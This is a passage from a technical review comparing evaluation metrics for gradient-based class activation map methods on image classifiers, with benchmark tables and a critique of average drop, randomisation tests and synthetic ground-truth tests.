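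| | Average drop | Increase | Deletion drop | Coherency | Complexity | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGrad-CAM | 20.42 | 32.51 | 40.24 | 90.82 | 30.98 | 78.81 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 22.44 | 26.65 | 38.00 | 96.23 | 31.90 | 79.01 |
| LayerCAM | 22.47 | 27.18 | 37.65 | 96.15 | 30.51 | 79.60 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.67 | 29.99 | 38.68 | 89.58 | 30.06 | 78.14 |
| HiResCAM | 25.07 | 27.72 | 35.66 | 90.44 | 27.90 | 78.39 |
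| Random weights | 72.39 | 4.64 | 15.07 | 60.94 | 16.84 | 46.40 |

In Cai's evaluation, which used a large sample, XGrad-CAM beats Grad-CAM on every measure except complexity. This agrees with the small advantage that Fu and colleagues found in their own confidence test.

The ranking doesn't follow how well the methods meet the axioms, though. HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM give every feature map the same total, so they have identical sensitivity and conservation errors, yet XGrad-CAM has the smallest average drop and HiResCAM the largest of the five real methods. They would score similarly if the axioms measured the same thing as these metrics. LayerCAM, which discards negative gradients, has the highest ADCC in the table.

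### Results at earlier layers

Cai repeated the comparison at the last convolutional layer, before the normalisation and ReLU that usually follow it. For the Swin Transformers, which process images with attention, the comparison used the first normalisation layer of the last block. The table gives the average drop for some of the networks.

| | XGrad-CAM | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
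| ResNet-18 | 48.36 | 21.47 | 20.03 | 72.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 40.03 | 18.00 | 16.91 | 67.85 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 55.12 | 15.90 | 16.97 | 72.05 |
| Swin-T | 76.20 | 89.56 | 85.97 | 70.38 |
| Swin-L | 72.15 | 86.57 | 81.60 | 67.07 |

On the convolutional networks in the table, XGrad-CAM falls far behind Grad-CAM. Cai doesn't explain this, but a likely cause is that XGrad-CAM divides by a sum that negative activations before a ReLU can bring close to zero. HiResCAM doesn't divide by this sum, and it does well.

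This can't fully explain the results on VGG-16, where the average drop at this layer was 77.24% for XGrad-CAM, 73.26% for HiResCAM and 74.95% for random weights.

On the Swin Transformers, XGrad-CAM does better than Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, but all three do worse than random weights. Cai suggests that a simple approximation based on derivatives can't capture attention. Grad-CAM does much better at the layer just before pooling, with an average drop of 31.89% on Swin-T.

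A newer comparison probably has the same problem with negative activations. Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026), in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, tested XGrad-CAM at the final convolutional layer on 500 ImageNet images per network. They also used insertion and deletion, which restore or remove pixels in order of attribution and average the class probability along the way. A better map scores higher on insertion and lower on deletion.

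| | Insertion | Deletion | Average drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121: XGrad-CAM | 0.444 | 0.184 | 59.0 |
| DenseNet-121: Grad-CAM | 0.517 | 0.097 | 52.8 |
| DenseNet-121: Grad-CAM++ | 0.578 | 0.094 | 38.9 |
| DenseNet-121: ADAPT-CAM | 0.582 | 0.089 | 16.8 |
| ResNet-50: XGrad-CAM | 0.498 | 0.122 | 64.9 |
| ResNet-50: Grad-CAM | 0.508 | 0.093 | 54.1 |
| ResNet-50: Grad-CAM++ | 0.506 | 0.122 | 41.2 |
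| ResNet-50: ADAPT-CAM | 0.530 | 0.084 | 19.1 |

Sahar and colleagues propose ADAPT-CAM. XGrad-CAM also did worse than Grad-CAM on photographs of flowers, with an average drop of 62.6% compared with 33.0%. These are poor results for XGrad-CAM as people may run it, but they provide little evidence about its axioms, because the two methods would have scored the same at the layer directly before the pooling.

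The two benchmarks also give different results for Grad-CAM. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Cai reports an average drop of 16.9% at the last convolutional layer, while Sahar and colleagues report 54.1%. As Eshghi and colleagues note, papers on gradient-based CAM methods don't share one benchmark, so it isn't safe to compare a figure from one paper with a figure from another.

### Why masking favours broad heatmaps

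Broad heatmaps have an advantage in masking tests, and this advantage can reverse a ranking. Multiplying the activations at each position by the rescaled heatmap shows this in the example network. The last column gives the relative drop from the original score of 14.

| | Map divided by its maximum | Score after masking | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | (1, 0.63) | 12.13 | 13.4% |
| XGrad-CAM | (0.76, 1) | 12.05 | 13.9% |
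| Ablation-CAM | (0.88, 1) | 13 | 7.1% |
| Grad-CAM | (0.57, 1) | 10.57 | 24.5% |
| Same value everywhere | (1, 1) | 14 | 0% |

HiResCAM gives the correct contribution for both positions, while Ablation-CAM ranks them in the wrong order. Ablation-CAM still has only about half the drop of HiResCAM, because its map is flatter. A map with the same value everywhere gets a perfect drop score without using the network. It would also do well on the deletion metric, since multiplying by 1 minus the map blacks out the entire image.

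Cai acknowledges this problem and cites Fake-CAM, a deliberately useless method that gives the same value to every pixel but one. It gets nearly perfect results for average drop, increase in confidence and coherency.

Cai's choice of output shows how large the effect could be in practice. With Grad-CAM on ResNet-18, explaining the class score alone gave an average drop of 30.2% and a complexity of 27.6%. Adding the logarithm of the probability reduced the average drop by 11.5 points to 18.7%, about ten times the difference between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on that network. It also raised the complexity to 38.7%, so some of the improvement may come from showing the network more of the image.

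Which method scores better can also change when a method's heatmaps change shape. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM++ highlighted only the fingers, while Grad-CAM highlighted the whole hand and some of its surroundings. Grad-CAM had the better average drop over 200 images, at 53.7% compared with 97.4% for Grad-CAM++. The paper concludes that the network uses the whole hand. Grad-CAM also did better on insertion and deletion, which supports this conclusion, but the average drop alone could not show whether Grad-CAM scored better for that reason or because the metric favors larger maps.

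Insertion and deletion use only the order of the pixels, so a map doesn't score better on them simply by having high values everywhere. This makes ADAPT-CAM's results suspicious. On DenseNet-121, ADAPT-CAM beats Grad-CAM++ by only 0.004 on insertion and 0.005 on deletion, but its average drop is less than half that of Grad-CAM++. One would expect this pattern if the two methods ranked the pixels about equally well and ADAPT-CAM produced broader maps.

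Removing pixels in ranked order still creates images unlike the training data. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that the results depend on the size of the regions removed, on what replaces them, and on whether one measures confidence in the predicted class or the true one. One remedy is to retrain the network on the altered images. Hooker and colleagues did this in an earlier benchmark and found that several attribution methods did little better than a random ranking. But the retrained network may use different features from the original.

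None of these metrics can test conservation, because average drop starts by rescaling the heatmap, and insertion and deletion use only the order of its values.

### Randomisation tests

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed checks that change the network or its training labels rather than the image. One replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, and another trains the network on shuffled labels. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the original network had learned. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* recounts that these tests found some saliency methods insensitive to the weights or the labels. A heatmap can look convincing just because it follows the edges in the picture.

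Sixt and colleagues later used random weights to test propagation rules, and Binder and colleagues objected that the similarity measure favours noisy heatmaps. The tests can therefore show that a method's heatmaps don't depend on the network's weights, but a higher score doesn't mean a more accurate heatmap.

In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) randomised the final classifier and found that heatmaps made by decomposing the activations barely changed. Such heatmaps can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

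Cai ran a related check without changing the weights. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Cai targeted the class to which ResNet-18 assigned the lowest probability, a yellow lady's slipper orchid. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ still highlighted the animals, while Grad-CAM highlighted almost nothing. This is a serious failure for LayerCAM, which had the highest ADCC among the methods compared above on VGG-16.

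### Tests with known answers

An alternative is to build a task where researchers know which pixels matter. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists 119 papers that compare explanations with a dataset's ground truth. In 69, people marked the correct regions, which tests whether an explanation looks plausible to a human. The other 50 used synthetic data, which can test whether an explanation matches the model.

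Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The backgrounds came from the same distribution for all six classes, so they couldn't help identify the shape. The networks reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers took the shape's pixels as the correct answer and used ten attribution methods to check which metrics agreed with it.

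Average drop had the lowest correlation with the correct answer of all the metrics tested. ROAD had a higher correlation. It blends removed pixels into their surroundings and compares removing the least important pixels first with removing the most important first. ARCC, which Domeniconi and colleagues made by replacing average drop with ROAD in the ADCC formula, had the highest correlation on this dataset.

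Another test used deliberately useless maps on 1,000 ImageNet images. A map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels did about as well as real methods on average drop and ADCC, because it just darkens the image and has a complexity of 50%. If the network lost 10% of its confidence on the darker image and coherency was perfect, the ADCC would be 73%, compared with 78% to 80% for the real methods on VGG-16. The useless maps scored low on ROAD and ARCC, as they should.

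This is good evidence against ranking methods by average drop, including in Cai's benchmark. It doesn't show whether the axioms help, because XGrad-CAM was not among the ten methods. Even the synthetic ground truth is approximate, because a network could recognise a triangle from one corner, and a heatmap that correctly highlighted only that corner would match the full shape poorly.

Comparing heatmaps with human annotations is a less direct test of what the network relied on. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared heatmaps with the outlines of brain tumours and with boxes around everyday objects. They left out average drop because of its known flaws. HiResCAM was the strongest of their eight baselines. Their new method improved on HiResCAM's pointing accuracy for tumours by 71%, and part of the gain came from combining layers with different resolutions. Combining layers added 21 percentage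 points for the smallest objects and 1 point for the largest.

In their theory, the error in a heatmap's weights is how far they differ from the gradients. HiResCAM uses the exact gradients, so it has no error. The new method uses a simplified version of the gradients, so it is less exact, but it was better at finding tumours.
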